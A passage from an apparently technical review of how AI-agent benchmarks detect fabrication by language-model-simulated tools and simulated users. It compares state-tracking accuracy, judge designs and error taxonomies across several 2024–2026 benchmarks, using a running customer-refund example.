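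### The running shoes

Whether a statement counts as unsupported depends heavily on the scenario file. In Chuang and colleagues' example conversation, the tool's reply to a shoe search contains about 50 values, including ratings of 4.6, 4.3 and 4.7 stars, stock counts of 5, 7 and 4, and a charge of $25.99 for next-day delivery.

Chuang and colleagues do not print the system facts for this conversation, so a reader can't tell whether the reply is correct. The ratings, stock counts and shipping charges are correct if the system facts for this customer list them, but are tool hallucinations by the paper's definition if the facts list only the products and prices.

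The tool returns "n/a" for each merchant's name and product link, which suggests that it was not inventing something to fill every gap. Chuang and colleagues removed brand names before publication, but these fields were already blank during the run, because the agent tells the customer that the results lacked merchant names and links. The scenario may have contained a detailed catalogue that lacked those two fields. Or the model may have invented ordinary details, such as ratings and delivery charges, but not a shop's identity.

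The 1.33% tool hallucination rate may be low because the files were thorough enough to leave the tools little to invent, or because the judge accepted plausible but unsupported ratings and shipping charges. The published example is compatible with both explanations. Printing the system facts next to the conversation would have shown readers which one applies to this run, and a judge that listed the source of each value could show it for every run.

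### When a confused customer gets something wrong

Some simulated users are supposed to make mistakes. Besides the default power user, Chuang and colleagues have an ambiguous user, who leaves out key information at first, and a confused user, who asks for guidance and may misunderstand the system's responses. Suppose the agent tells a confused Maya that she has 30 days from delivery, and she replies, "So I have until 30 May?" Under a literal reading of the definition, her reply is a user hallucination because it is inconsistent with the agent's message, even though the persona calls for this kind of misunderstanding.

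A reasonable way to decide is to look for something in the conversation that Maya could have misunderstood. Here she has confused 30 days with the 30th of the month, so the mistake is role-play. If she said the agent had told her that her card had expired, when it had never mentioned this, she would have fabricated the claim. Giving her order number as 7713 is a less obvious case. Real people swap digits, but the confused persona covers misunderstanding the system, and the correct number is in her own file. Unless the scenario asks for this slip, it should count as a fabrication.

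The judge can make this distinction only if it is given the persona, because otherwise it cannot identify a mistake as part of the role. Chuang and colleagues do not list the persona among the scenario's fields, so their hallucination judge may not have it.

The user hallucination rate was 0.67% for the power user, 1.87% for the confused user and 2.75% for the ambiguous user. If role-play caused most of the increase, the confused user should have the highest rate, because it is the persona that may make mistakes. But with 510 conversations per persona, these rates are about 3, 10 and 14 conversations, so the order of the confused and ambiguous users could be due to chance. The ambiguous user's rate is still high for a persona whose only instruction is to leave things out. This may be because the agent has to ask this user more questions, which gives the user more opportunities to invent answers.

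People make mistakes too, so an evaluator who treats every user mistake as a simulator fault and removes it will get cleaner labels but a less realistic test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people and finds that people cause more errors through ambiguity, misunderstanding and incomplete cooperation. Errors attributed to the agent were at 48.9% with simulated users and 24.5% with people.

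Designers can keep the mistakes by writing them into the scenario. If Maya's file says that she believes she paid $120 for the blender, the judge can recognise the wrong price as part of the role, and the designer can decide in advance how a good agent should respond. Similarly, a detailed persona can give small talk a basis in the scenario. One of Barres and colleagues' telecom users is a 64-year-old retired librarian who photographs her grandchildren and worries about losing the pictures when asked to restart her phone. If she mentions the photographs, the remark comes from her persona, whereas a user with a one-line persona would have had to invent it.

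### Removing facts on purpose

Chuang and colleagues tested how much complete scenarios matter by randomly deleting some of the facts while keeping the same agent. The tool hallucination rate rose steadily as they deleted more system facts, and the user hallucination rate rose steadily as they deleted more user facts. They conclude that missing facts cause the simulators to fabricate information and that their careful work on the scenario files keeps the default rates low.

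The conclusion is plausible, but they do not say whether the judge saw the original scenario or the reduced one. This affects which responses count as hallucinations. Suppose the delivery date is missing from the tool's copy of Maya's system facts, or the order number from the simulated user's copy of her user facts:

| Response after the deletion | Judge has the original facts | Judge has the reduced facts |
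|---|---|---|
| Tool: delivered on 9 May | Contradicted: hallucination | Silent: hallucination |
| Tool: delivered on 3 May, by a lucky guess | Stated: no hallucination | Silent: hallucination |
| Tool: no delivery date on file | Contradicted: hallucination | Supported in a closed world: no hallucination |
| Maya: my order number is 5520 | Contradicted: hallucination | Silent: no hallucination if the judge looks only for contradictions |
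| Maya: I don't have the order number | Contradicted: hallucination | Supported in a closed world: no hallucination |

A judge with the original facts would penalise a tool for truthfully reporting that it had no delivery date, or a simulated user for admitting that she didn't have her order number. Some of the increase in hallucination rates could then come from simulators that responded correctly given the facts they had. A judge with the reduced facts would not make this mistake, so a higher tool hallucination rate would be better evidence that the simulated tools invented facts.

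The user hallucination rate rose, so the judge probably did more than look for contradictions with the reduced facts, either because it had the original facts or because it applied a broader test than the written definition. The tool results do not show which, because an invented delivery date would usually count as a hallucination with either set of facts. Chuang and colleagues could find out how much of the increase was invention by counting the flagged responses that merely reported that something was missing.

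## How do simulated tools fabricate, and how is it detected?

A simulated tool may make things up because it lacks facts, but it can also go wrong when it has all the facts it needs. *EnvSimBench*, which tests language models as substitutes for coded tools, identifies three ways they fail: they invent things, contradict themselves within one reply, and lose earlier changes.

Simulated tools can invent records or rules. When an agent asked for a trend analysis of a single stock, Toyota, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the tool, analysed Toyota correctly but added a full analysis of Sony, including moving averages and a confidence score. In the case of the wildlife observations, three models rejected the agent's entries for having invalid latitudes, though one of these was 38.75, a valid latitude.

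A reply contradicts itself when its parts can't all be true. If a tool gives the total for Maya Lind's order as $80 but lists items that add up to $95, at least one number is wrong. A program can catch this by adding up the items, without knowing the scenario.

A simulated tool can lose an earlier change, for example by showing no refund when order 7731 is looked up after the refund. This usually happens because the model simulating the tool has to work out the current state from a long conversation. But models sometimes ignore the state even when the prompt contains it. When an agent tried to mark a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulating the tool, replied that the task was already completed, although the prompt listed it as "in progress".

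Evaluators can detect these failures by running the same call through real code and comparing the results, or by having a judge compare the simulated tool's reply with the scenario. Comparison with code is most useful for deciding before a test how far to trust a simulator, while a judge is most useful for checking the simulator during the test.

### Comparing the simulator with real code

*EnvSimBench* contains 400 tool calls from 167 environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service, all of which run as Python code. For each call, the model playing the tool receives the complete state before the call (s), the call itself (a) and the tool's code (c). It returns a reply (ô) and a list of changes to the state (Δ̂), which a program then applies:

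(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, c)

ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

Running the code gives the true reply o and the true new state s′. The benchmark scores the two parts of the prediction separately:

Feedback Match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

Config Match = 1 if ŝ′ = s′, otherwise 0

For Maya's refund, Feedback Match would check the success message. Config Match would check that order 7731 now has an $80 refund and that everything else is as the code would leave it.

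This is easier than simulating a tool in a live conversation, because the model doesn't have to keep track of earlier changes or infer the tool's rules. It also means the benchmark measures errors in a single step, not how often a simulator loses track over ten turns.

Of the 400 calls, 100 change nothing because they fail (20) or only read data (80). Another 50 change one or two fields, 200 change three to six, and 50 change seven to twelve. The table gives Feedback Match / Config Match in percent. The last row shows a small 4-billion-parameter model that the benchmark's developers trained for the task.

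| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 22 | 76.5 / 8.5 | 26 / 4 | 72.5 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 / 100 | 84 / 46 | 65 / 17 | 42 / 24 | 69.0 / 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 17.5 | 74 / 26 | 74.5 / 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 / 100 | 96 / 48 | 68 / 17.5 | 68 / 18 | 74.0 / 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 99 | 10 / 40 | 12.5 / 12 | 12 / 16 | 25.5 / 37.8 |
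| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 / 99 | 32 / 50 | 22 / 16 | 8 / 22 | 33.0 / 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77 / 100 | 94 / 44 | 81.5 / 14 | 70 / 28 | 80.5 / 41.0 |
| Trained 4B model | 78 / 99 | 92 / 58 | 89.5 / 23.5 | 30 / 12 | 79.5 / 45.3 |

When nothing changes, the models almost always get the state right, since the correct list of changes is empty. With one change, the seven general models get between 36% and 72% of states right, and with five changes none gets more than 4%. The trained model has the best overall state score but gets only 2% right with five changes.

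The decline is uneven because some large changes are repetitive. Blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar adds ten entries, but models usually get this right because the entries all follow one pattern. Accuracy fell similarly in a larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 at each number of changes from 0 to 12. In that set, 53–81% of states were correct at one change, 22–39% at two and 1–6% at five.

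The models in the table answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, most of them did little better at predicting the state:

| Model | Feedback Match, 300 state-changing calls: without → with reasoning | Config Match, same calls: without → with | Config Match, all 400, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 10.0 → 19.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3 → 69.7 | 23.0 → 24.7 | 43.5 |
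| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 → 74.0 | 22.7 → 22.7 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 → 86.3 | 22.7 → 24.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 → 60.7 | 17.3 → 19.7 | 39.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3 → 20.3 | 22.7 → 22.3 | 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 81.7 → 80.7 | 21.3 → 22.0 | 41.3 |

DeepSeek's state score on these calls nearly doubled, but it started very low. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

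### Not every mismatch is a fabrication

These scores are not hallucination rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mostly because it returned the error message, such as "Security not found", without the data structure that the code puts around it. An agent would still have understood the message.

Some values can't be predicted because they depend on when the call runs. One call checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but put the time 34 seconds later than the code did, so its state counted as wrong. Such values appear in 23–28% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes. Even counting all of those states as correct would raise GPT-5.4's state score on these 250 calls from 19% to only about 42%.

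Many other errors are omissions. Where the code also created something new, such as a log entry, models left it out in 68–79% of the failures. An omission can spoil a test, but it doesn't add unsupported information.

Some of the failures are real inventions. When an agent returned rented equipment, four models gave it the same new status, which was plausible but does not appear in the code. Because four models made the same guess, a judge that is also a language model may accept it.

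*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a judge that doesn't require exact matches everywhere. The judge rates each simulated reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, and the average is converted to a score out of 100. Over 2,170 samples, the paper's own trained simulator scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. The best score for web search was 37.8, compared with 70.1 for tools reached through the Model Context Protocol. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct replies, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, so the problem remains even under a more forgiving comparison.

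### A right reply with a wrong state behind it

On the password check, six of the seven models in *EnvSimBench* returned exactly the right reply, but none of them got the state right. When DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini got the state wrong on calls with five changes, they still gave the right reply in 73–90% of cases.

Suppose the tool reports to Maya's agent that the $80 refund succeeded, but the stored state records a refund to her account balance instead of her card. Every message in the transcript is correct. If the agent later looks up the order, the tool may report the wrong destination, and a judge reading the transcript can notice the conflict. If nobody looks it up, the error appears only in the final state, which doesn't match the expected outcome.

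A judge that reads only the transcript will therefore catch some of these errors late and miss others. To find them when they happen, an evaluator has to save the state after every tool call and check both the state and the reply.

### How well can a model keep track of the state?

In the benchmark of Chuang and colleagues, a state tracker maintains the state. To test how much the choice of tracker matters, they replaced the default model, GPT-5o, with the weaker GPT-4o and changed nothing else. The tool hallucination rate rose from 1.33% to 3.61% (standard errors 0.53 and 0.88 percentage points), or from roughly 7 conversations out of 510 to roughly 18. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so the effect is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

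Their explanation is that the tools read from the tracked state, so a wrong state leads to wrong replies. This is plausible, but it means the label can identify the wrong component. If the tracker wrongly records Maya's refund as $800 and the tool repeats that figure at the next lookup, the judge will label this a tool hallucination. An evaluator who responded by using a better model for the tool would leave the tracker's error in place.

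Chuang and colleagues also had three people check 50 tracked states, each taken immediately after a tool call. By majority vote, 92% were correct. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). With only 50 states, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

This looks far better than the results with real code, but the two tests are hard to compare. The annotators judged whether a state was correct, while Config Match requires every field to be identical, including timestamps. Chuang and colleagues also don't report how many of the 50 calls changed the state. Models almost always get the state right after a lookup, which doesn't change it. If most of the 50 calls were lookups, the four errors could mean a high error rate on the calls that did change the state.

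At an 8% error rate per call, a run with three tool calls, like Maya's, would have a 22% chance of at least one wrong state if errors were independent. The tracker can correct itself when it rereads the history, but 22% is still far above the 1.33% of runs with a tool hallucination label, so most wrong states presumably never produce a reply that the judge flags.

### StateGen's state manager

Khedar and colleagues use a similar component, the state manager, in StateGen. It works as follows:

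1. The system facts become the initial state, S₀.
2. The agent makes a tool call, a_t.
3. The tool simulator reads the call, the state S_{t−1} and a template describing what the tool can do, and writes a reply, r_t.
4. The state manager reads the old state, the call and the reply, and writes the new state: S_t = LLM_state(S_{t−1}, a_t, r_t).
5. The next call starts from S_t.

A conversation can have ten turns with five tool calls each. Specialised sub-agents, such as one for a customer's finances and another for disputes, use the same state, so they are less likely to contradict each other. The state manager runs at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

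The main weakness is in step 4. The manager edits its previous answer, so a mistake carries forward unless a later edit happens to correct it. The manager also takes the tool's reply as input. It is prompted to admit new facts only from authorised writes, but no program enforces this. If a lookup returns an invented second order for Maya, the manager may copy that order into the state, and every later reply that mentions it will then look correct. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the manager, as a language model and not a database, may mishandle transactions involving several records. Models do badly at these transactions when real code checks them.

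StateGen's checks on its scenarios are another safeguard against fabrication. Besides confirming that the records match, a program looks for near-duplicate scenarios using the similarity

sim(x, y) = 2M / (|x| + |y|),

where M is the total length of the matching passages and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two texts. It flags descriptions that score 0.85 or more and goals that score 0.90 or more. Several language models can then vote on questions such as whether the final state is plausible and whether the persona fits the user's intent, and at least half of them must approve. This is sensible, but it tests the scenario and not what the tool does with it.

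The score of 9.66 out of 10 for tool-call hallucination doesn't test that either, since it rates the agent. The score was also lower in other collections of conversations, at 8.62 over 12,224 training conversations for a customer-relations assistant and 7.93 over 3,143 conversations in a separate benchmark set.

Khedar and colleagues haven't calibrated the judge against human ratings or reported a run without the state manager, which would show how much it helps. A direct test would be fairly easy. StateGen already produces S_{t−1} and r_t for every call, so a judge could compare each reply with the state the tool was given. That comparison would miss a fabrication already in the state, so the judge would also need the system facts and the earlier writes.

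### Having a model write the code instead

A language model can also write a tool's code before the test instead of writing each of the tool's replies during it. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for apps that depend on personal accounts, such as Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark.

The researchers set up test accounts on the real services, and human annotators write valid calls for each tool. A model then produces faulty versions of these calls, with missing fields, wrong data types, out-of-range values or parameters that contradict each other. The researchers run both the valid and faulty calls on the real service and record the replies. A model uses these records to write a Python program that imitates the tool, including its error messages. The program saves changes to a file, so a calendar event that an agent creates is still there at the next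 call.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 25 successful and 25 failed calls recorded from Lark's 14 tools. They reconstructed the state before each call and gave it to the simulated tool. For comparison, they tested a version based only on the tools' documentation.

| Basis for the simulated tool | Valid calls accepted, of 25 | Invalid calls rejected, of 25 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
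| Documentation only | 12 | 17 | 58% |
| Recorded calls and replies | 23 | 24 | 94% |

The documentation-only version rejected 13 valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to constraints the model hallucinated. The "invalid" latitudes were the same kind of error. The 94% refers only to predicting whether a call succeeds. On METEOR, which measures text similarity from 0 to 1, the content of the replies scored 0.87 with the recordings and 0.32 without them.

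This small test on one app mainly shows the value of recording real calls. It doesn't show that code is better than model-written replies, which would require a comparison with a simulator that has the same recordings but uses a model to write each reply afresh. Even without that comparison, code has the advantage that its mistakes are usually repeatable. If the program wrongly rejects a valid call, it will do so for every agent in the same situation, and someone can find the faulty line and fix it.

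Replaying real replies is another way to limit invention. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the replies of 993 real tools and returns a stored one when the agent's call matches. If the call differs only in a minor detail, a model writes a new reply based on the closest stored ones. Otherwise, the agent gets an error. Of 124,765 calls, 51.5% received a stored reply, 13.8% a new one and 34.7% an error. Gholami and colleagues also replay stored replies but let a model write the missing ones.

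Lu and colleagues built each task from a known sequence of calls whose replies are in the store, so they argue that the errors do little harm. That is reasonable when the agent follows the expected sequence, but an agent that takes a different valid route may get an error where the real service would have answered, and such an error is false information too. The method also wouldn't work for Maya's refund, because Lu and colleagues chose only tools that keep no state between calls.

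### Coded tools or model-written tools?

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one between the reliability of code and the scale that models make possible. Models also do more than save labour. *Qwen-AgentWorld* points out that they can simulate services that nobody can safely run in a test, and can produce rare faults on request. One of its experiments trained a search agent entirely on invented search results that deliberately withheld full answers. The agent scored 50.3% on a test of real web searches, compared with 45.6% for one trained on a live search engine.

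Training can tolerate more errors than testing. One wrong reply among thousands of training conversations adds some noise, but in a test it can make an agent fail even though it did everything right. *Gecko* provides some evidence of this from an experiment in which a judge assessed the same solutions twice, once with replies from real tools and once with simulated replies. The judge rejected 3.3% of correct solutions with real replies and 8.7% with simulated ones. It accepted 12.5% of wrong solutions in both cases.

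Coded tools have their own faults. They contain bugs, they can only do what their designers thought of, and they can make a test unrealistic even if it is perfectly repeatable. Wang and colleagues object that the invented airline and shop tools of earlier benchmarks may behave quite differently from real systems.

For tests that score the final state, it is probably best to have code make every change to the state and language models supply material that is tedious to write by hand, such as product descriptions and ratings. The evaluator must generate that material once and store it so that every agent sees the same shop. Maya's refund needs a short function, which a language model can draft, to check the date, record $80 against the order and return a result. Khedar and colleagues are themselves looking into fixed program logic for structured updates.

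## How do simulated users fabricate, and how is it detected?

An evaluator can check a simulated tool against real code, but no program can compute the one correct next message for a simulated user, so people or language models have to compare the user's messages with its instructions. They usually look for all kinds of mistakes at once, and fabrication is often a small part of what they find.

Simulated users tend to make things up when the conversation calls for a fact they don't have, such as Maya Lind's postcode. In *ToolSandbox*, a test of assistants that send messages, set reminders and change phone settings, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) explain that a simulated user that knows its goal but not the expected result can't tell whether the agent has succeeded. As a result, the user may hallucinate when it has to judge an answer or supply a further detail. Simulated users also get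 facts wrong even when the scenario specifies them. In tests by Barres and colleagues, some invented or misstated their payment method or order status.

### Errors that are not fabrications

A simulated user can spoil a test without inventing anything. Suppose Maya's instructions tell her to wait for the agent's questions and to accept only a refund to her card:

| Error | What Maya does | Has she made anything up? |
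|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gives a postcode that isn't in her file | Yes |
| Early disclosure | Gives her name, email address and order number before the agent asks | No |
| Abandoned goal | Accepts store credit | No |
| Withheld information | Ignores the agent's request for her order number | No |
| Early ending | Confirms the refund and ends the conversation in the same message, before the agent can issue it | No |

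The categories can overlap. If Maya withholds her order number by claiming not to have one, she is also fabricating, because the claim contradicts her file.

An evaluator who adds all these errors together loses information, because they have different effects and need different remedies. An early ending can make the task impossible, while early disclosure usually makes it easier. Adding facts to Maya's file may stop her from inventing a postcode but won't stop her from leaving too soon.

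### What the annotators of τ²-Bench counted

Barres and colleagues had people check 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation. They had the general guidelines for simulated users, the instructions for that particular user, descriptions of any user tools, and the full record of messages and tool calls. They checked every user message against four criteria:

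- It follows the general guidelines.
- It follows the user's own instructions.
- It uses the user's tools correctly.
- It continues the conversation naturally and consistently.

The annotators then labeled each error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign if it did not. An appendix lists the errors by type. One type, "ungrounded reference", covers contextual details that the user invents or misstates. The last column below shows the number of these errors per conversation.

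| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors | Ungrounded references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) | 15 (15%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) | 2 (4%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) | 0 (0%) |

The paper's table and main text report three critical errors in telecom, but the table's caption reports zero. Three is the better figure because it and the five benign errors add up to the total of eight. In all eight, the simulated user emitted the marker for a transfer to a human before the agent had called the transfer tool. This error is critical only if the task required the transfer.

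Airline and retail have similar overall error rates, but ungrounded references were almost four times as common in airline. None of the telecom users' errors was a fabrication. Treating retail's 40% error rate as a hallucination rate would overstate hallucination by a factor of ten. Of the 20 retail errors, 11 broke conversation rules, such as those on turn-taking, 4 left out something the user had to ask for, and 3 ended the conversation early.

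The critical-error rate doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur either. Barres and colleagues found that agents usually recovered easily from ungrounded references, and that most critical errors came from missing requests or early endings. In one retail case, the user confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

The researchers attribute the lower telecom rate to the user's tools, which give the simulated user a phone to consult and limit what it can do. This explanation is plausible and fits the absence of fabrications. But the telecom tasks differ from the others in many other ways, and the researchers had not yet tried giving tools to the airline and retail users, which would have been a fairer test.

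### User errors and user hallucinations in the same runs

Chuang and colleagues score the two measures separately, so their persona experiment shows how much they differ. The last column below is a minimum, calculated as if every run with a user hallucination had also failed because of the user.

| Persona | Runs with a user hallucination | Runs that failed through user error | Share of those failures with no user hallucination |
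|---|---|---|---|
| Power user | 0.67% | 3.55% | At least 81% |
| Confused user | 1.87% | 5.14% | At least 64% |
| Ambiguous user | 2.75% | 5.50% | At least 50% |

With the default power user, at least four in five user-caused failures involved no fabrication that the judge noticed. Replacing the power user with the ambiguous user roughly quadruples the hallucination rate but raises the user-error rate by only about half. The power user is a sensible default for ranking agents, since failures then come mostly from the agent, but the headline user hallucination rate is therefore measured on the persona least prone to hallucinate.

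### Two low rates that mean different things

*τ-Knowledge*, the paper on Sierra's banking tasks, reports a much lower critical-error rate for simulated users than Barres and colleagues found in airline and retail tasks. The researchers sampled two conversations for each of 97 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the user. Two annotators familiar with customer service labelled every user message as correct, benign or critical. Four of the 194 conversations (2.1%) had a critical user error.

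The critical errors in *τ-Knowledge* include contradictory demands and requests that depart from the user's goal, as well as invented verification details, so the 4 conversations could include anywhere from zero to four fabrications. The paper doesn't report the number of benign errors, the category in which Barres and colleagues found most ungrounded references, so the 2.1% may leave out most of the fabrications.

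The rate of 4 wrong replies in 312 from *AppWorld-UL* looks similar but measures something different. Its simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. When the agent asks something, the model playing the user decides whether the question matches one on the list. If so, it gives the listed answer in its own words; otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. Most of the tasks in this check had only one listed question, so the user had few opportunities to invent anything. A 20-message conversation about a disputed bank charge would be a harder test.

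| Source | Simulated user | What annotators counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Any breach of four criteria | Conversation | 16–47% |
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Breaches that prevent success | Conversation | 6–13% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | GPT-5.2 | Errors that can prevent success | Conversation | 2.1% |
| *AppWorld-UL* | GPT-5.5 | Replies unlike a human's | Reply | 1.3% |

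Counting errors per conversation instead of per reply makes a large difference by itself. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.3% per reply would become 7.4% for a conversation with six replies. The studies also used different models, tasks and definitions. Newer models probably follow their instructions better, but the fall from 13% to 2.1% doesn't show by how much, and none of these four rates measures fabrication.

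### Criteria written for each task

Human annotation is slow, so several teams use a language model as the judge. The judge can apply one general list of errors to every conversation, or it can have a separate list for each task. Jain and Sandhu chose the second approach for UserProxyBench, which works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the criteria from the user's instructions, the general guidelines, the list of user tools and one sample conversation. The sample only shows what situations can arise and has no authority over what is correct.
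2. GPT-5.6-Sol reviews the criteria, checking for example that the instructions support each one and that a user could satisfy it.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 grades each conversation one criterion at a time, without knowing which model played the user.

For Maya, one criterion might be that she never states the delivery date before the agent does, accompanied by the line in her file that says she doesn't know it. This is more precise than asking a judge whether she hallucinated, because the judge has a specific claim to look for and the passage that rules it out.

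There are 2,141 criteria for 375 tasks, or 5.7 per task, in four families: groundedness, premature disclosure, goal deviation and missed information. A simulated user has to pass every criterion that applies to a conversation:

f_i = ∏_j 1{criterion j passes in conversation i}

UFS = (1/N) Σ_i f_i

Here f_i is 1 if the user passed every criterion in conversation i and 0 otherwise. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of the N conversations in which the user passed every criterion. This standard is strict, since a user that passed each criterion 97% of the time would score only about 0.84, assuming independent failures. The seven models that Jain and Sandhu tested as users, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent, scored between 0.60 and 0.86.

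The score has the same problem as a pooled error rate. Across 2,618 conversations, Jain and Sandhu count 480 failures of premature disclosure and 134 of goal deviation, but they give no total for groundedness. When they left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third, and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. The models' scores on disclosure had almost no correlation with their scores on everything else (0.07). A team that picked Gemma-26B over Qwen3.6-35B for its higher overall score would get a user that volunteers less but does worse on the remaining criteria, which include the ones on fabrication. Jain and Sandhu themselves recommend reading the score together with a breakdown of the failures. (The agent's success rate is no substitute, since it barely registers early disclosure.)

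Writing the criteria in advance also limits what the judge can find. For example, the judge would miss a postcode Maya made up if the criterion barred her only from inventing an email address, rather than any personal detail. The taxonomy has a category for users who contradict themselves, but none of the 2,141 criteria belongs to it. If Maya gave one address early on and a different one later, the judge would catch the contradiction only if another criterion happened to apply.

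### One list of errors for every task

The τ-bench software has a review feature in which a language model reads the simulated user's instructions and the conversation, then marks the errors in each user message by type and severity. The types include hallucination, breaking an instruction, missing a required action and disclosing information too early. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) used this feature to choose the simulated user for *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the airline, retail and telecom tests. They added an error type for non-fluent Japanese and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

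They tried three models as the user, each with three different agents. The ranges below cover the three agents.

| Simulated user | Conversations with any user error | Conversations with a critical user error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 53.7–62.8% | 18.3–23.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.6–77.6% | 34.3–50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.3–83.6% | 41.7–52.3% |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest error rates with all three agents, so Yano and colleagues adopted it. The comparison is useful for choosing a model because the judge and the list of errors stayed the same. But they publish only the totals, even though the feature gives every error a type. A conversation with one clumsy Japanese sentence counts the same as one with an invented order number, so a reader can't tell which of the three models hallucinates least.

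The rate of critical errors, which Yano and colleagues define as errors that affect the evaluation result, is also surprisingly high. In the conversations used to choose the simulator, they found such errors in 23.9% of those where GLM-5.2 played both user and agent. With the same pairing, only 85 of 834 benchmark runs (10.2%) failed for any reason, and a judge blamed the user for 43 of those. Unless the earlier conversations were much harder, many critical errors must have occurred in runs that the agent passed. The judge may have overrated their severity, or some may have helped the agent.

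Most of the user-caused failures in the benchmark runs happened because the simulated user ended the conversation too early. The rule about when to stop appears only in the general guidelines, which Yano and colleagues had translated into Japanese. When they restored the English guidelines and kept the conversation in Japanese, user-caused failures in retail fell from 36 to 12 with GLM-5.2 as the agent, and by about half with four other agents. Knowing the type of error made this fix possible. The fix probably did little to reduce fabrication, though the researchers didn't measure that.

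### Correcting messages before the agent sees them

Gholami and colleagues correct the simulated user's messages during the conversation. After the model playing the user writes a message, a second call to the same model checks it for eleven kinds of violation. If it finds any, a third call rewrites the message, and only the new version reaches the agent. In principle, this could remove an invented postcode before the agent looks it up.

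In a test on 1,272 messages, the checker flagged 543 and the fixer changed 536. Detected defects in the changed messages fell by 41%, from 335 to 197. The program that counted these defects looks for reused sentence patterns, repetition, and messages that are empty or don't move the conversation forward. It doesn't check facts, so the drop doesn't show whether fabrication decreased.

The checker mostly flagged problems of style. Of the messages it flagged, 76% reused a sentence pattern, and 40% were flagged for that alone. Gholami and colleagues call the pipeline mainly a phrasing intervention, "not a hallucination filter". The category closest to fabrication is contextual unawareness, which includes ignoring what the assistant has just said. The checker reported it in 27% of flagged messages. In a blind comparison, human judgment favoured the rewritten message in 26 of 34 cases of contextual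 unawareness, against 27 of 47 where the reused pattern was the only fault. The fixer may therefore remove some fabrications, though Gholami and colleagues did not count them.

The same experiments show that a simulated user can avoid being caught by leaving out details it could get wrong, such as an order number. As the user, GPT-4o-mini got almost the same quality score from a judge as Qwen3-32B without the checker (0.858 and 0.862). But it mentioned half as many names, identifiers and other specifics per message, and 43% of its messages mentioned none, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B.

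Hallucination rates have this problem too. Suppose one simulated user makes 20 checkable claims in a conversation and another makes 5, and each invents one. Both conversations get the same label, although the second user's rate of invention per claim is four times as high. Evaluators could fix this with little extra work by having the judge list the checkable claims and reporting the share that are unsupported. They should still report the rate per conversation, since one invented detail can be enough to ruin a run.

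### Telling the user what it doesn't know

In 2024, Lu, Holleis and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They added a "knowledge boundary" to the simulated user's prompt, stating what the user should and should not know, including part of the expected result. For Maya, the boundary might specify that she knows her order number, doesn't know the delivery date and expects $80 back on her card. If the agent offered her $60, she could object instead of guessing whether that was right. They also tried adding example dialogues. GPT-4o played both user and agent, and people labelled the errors in 1,032 conversations.

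| User's prompt | Hallucination | Failure to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, knowledge boundary and example dialogues | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The knowledge boundary reduced the number of conversations with hallucinations from about 128 to 80. The examples then reduced it only to 72, which could be chance, but cut failures to follow instructions from 40 to 8. A combined error rate would have made the two improvements look similar, even though they fixed different problems. The hallucination rate was about the same with Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent (6.4% and 7.15%), so these fabrications seem to come mostly from the simulated user and not from how the agent talks to it.

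Later benchmarks use versions of the same idea, including the "known" and "unknown" fields of Barres and colleagues and the much tighter question list in *AppWorld-UL*. But a simulated user who knows part of the expected result can give it away. *τ-Knowledge* warns that many simulated users become "unwitting oracles" that reveal to the agent how the conversation is supposed to turn out. Giving the user more facts can therefore replace fabrication with early disclosure, and an evaluator who tracks only hallucinations would count this as an improvement.

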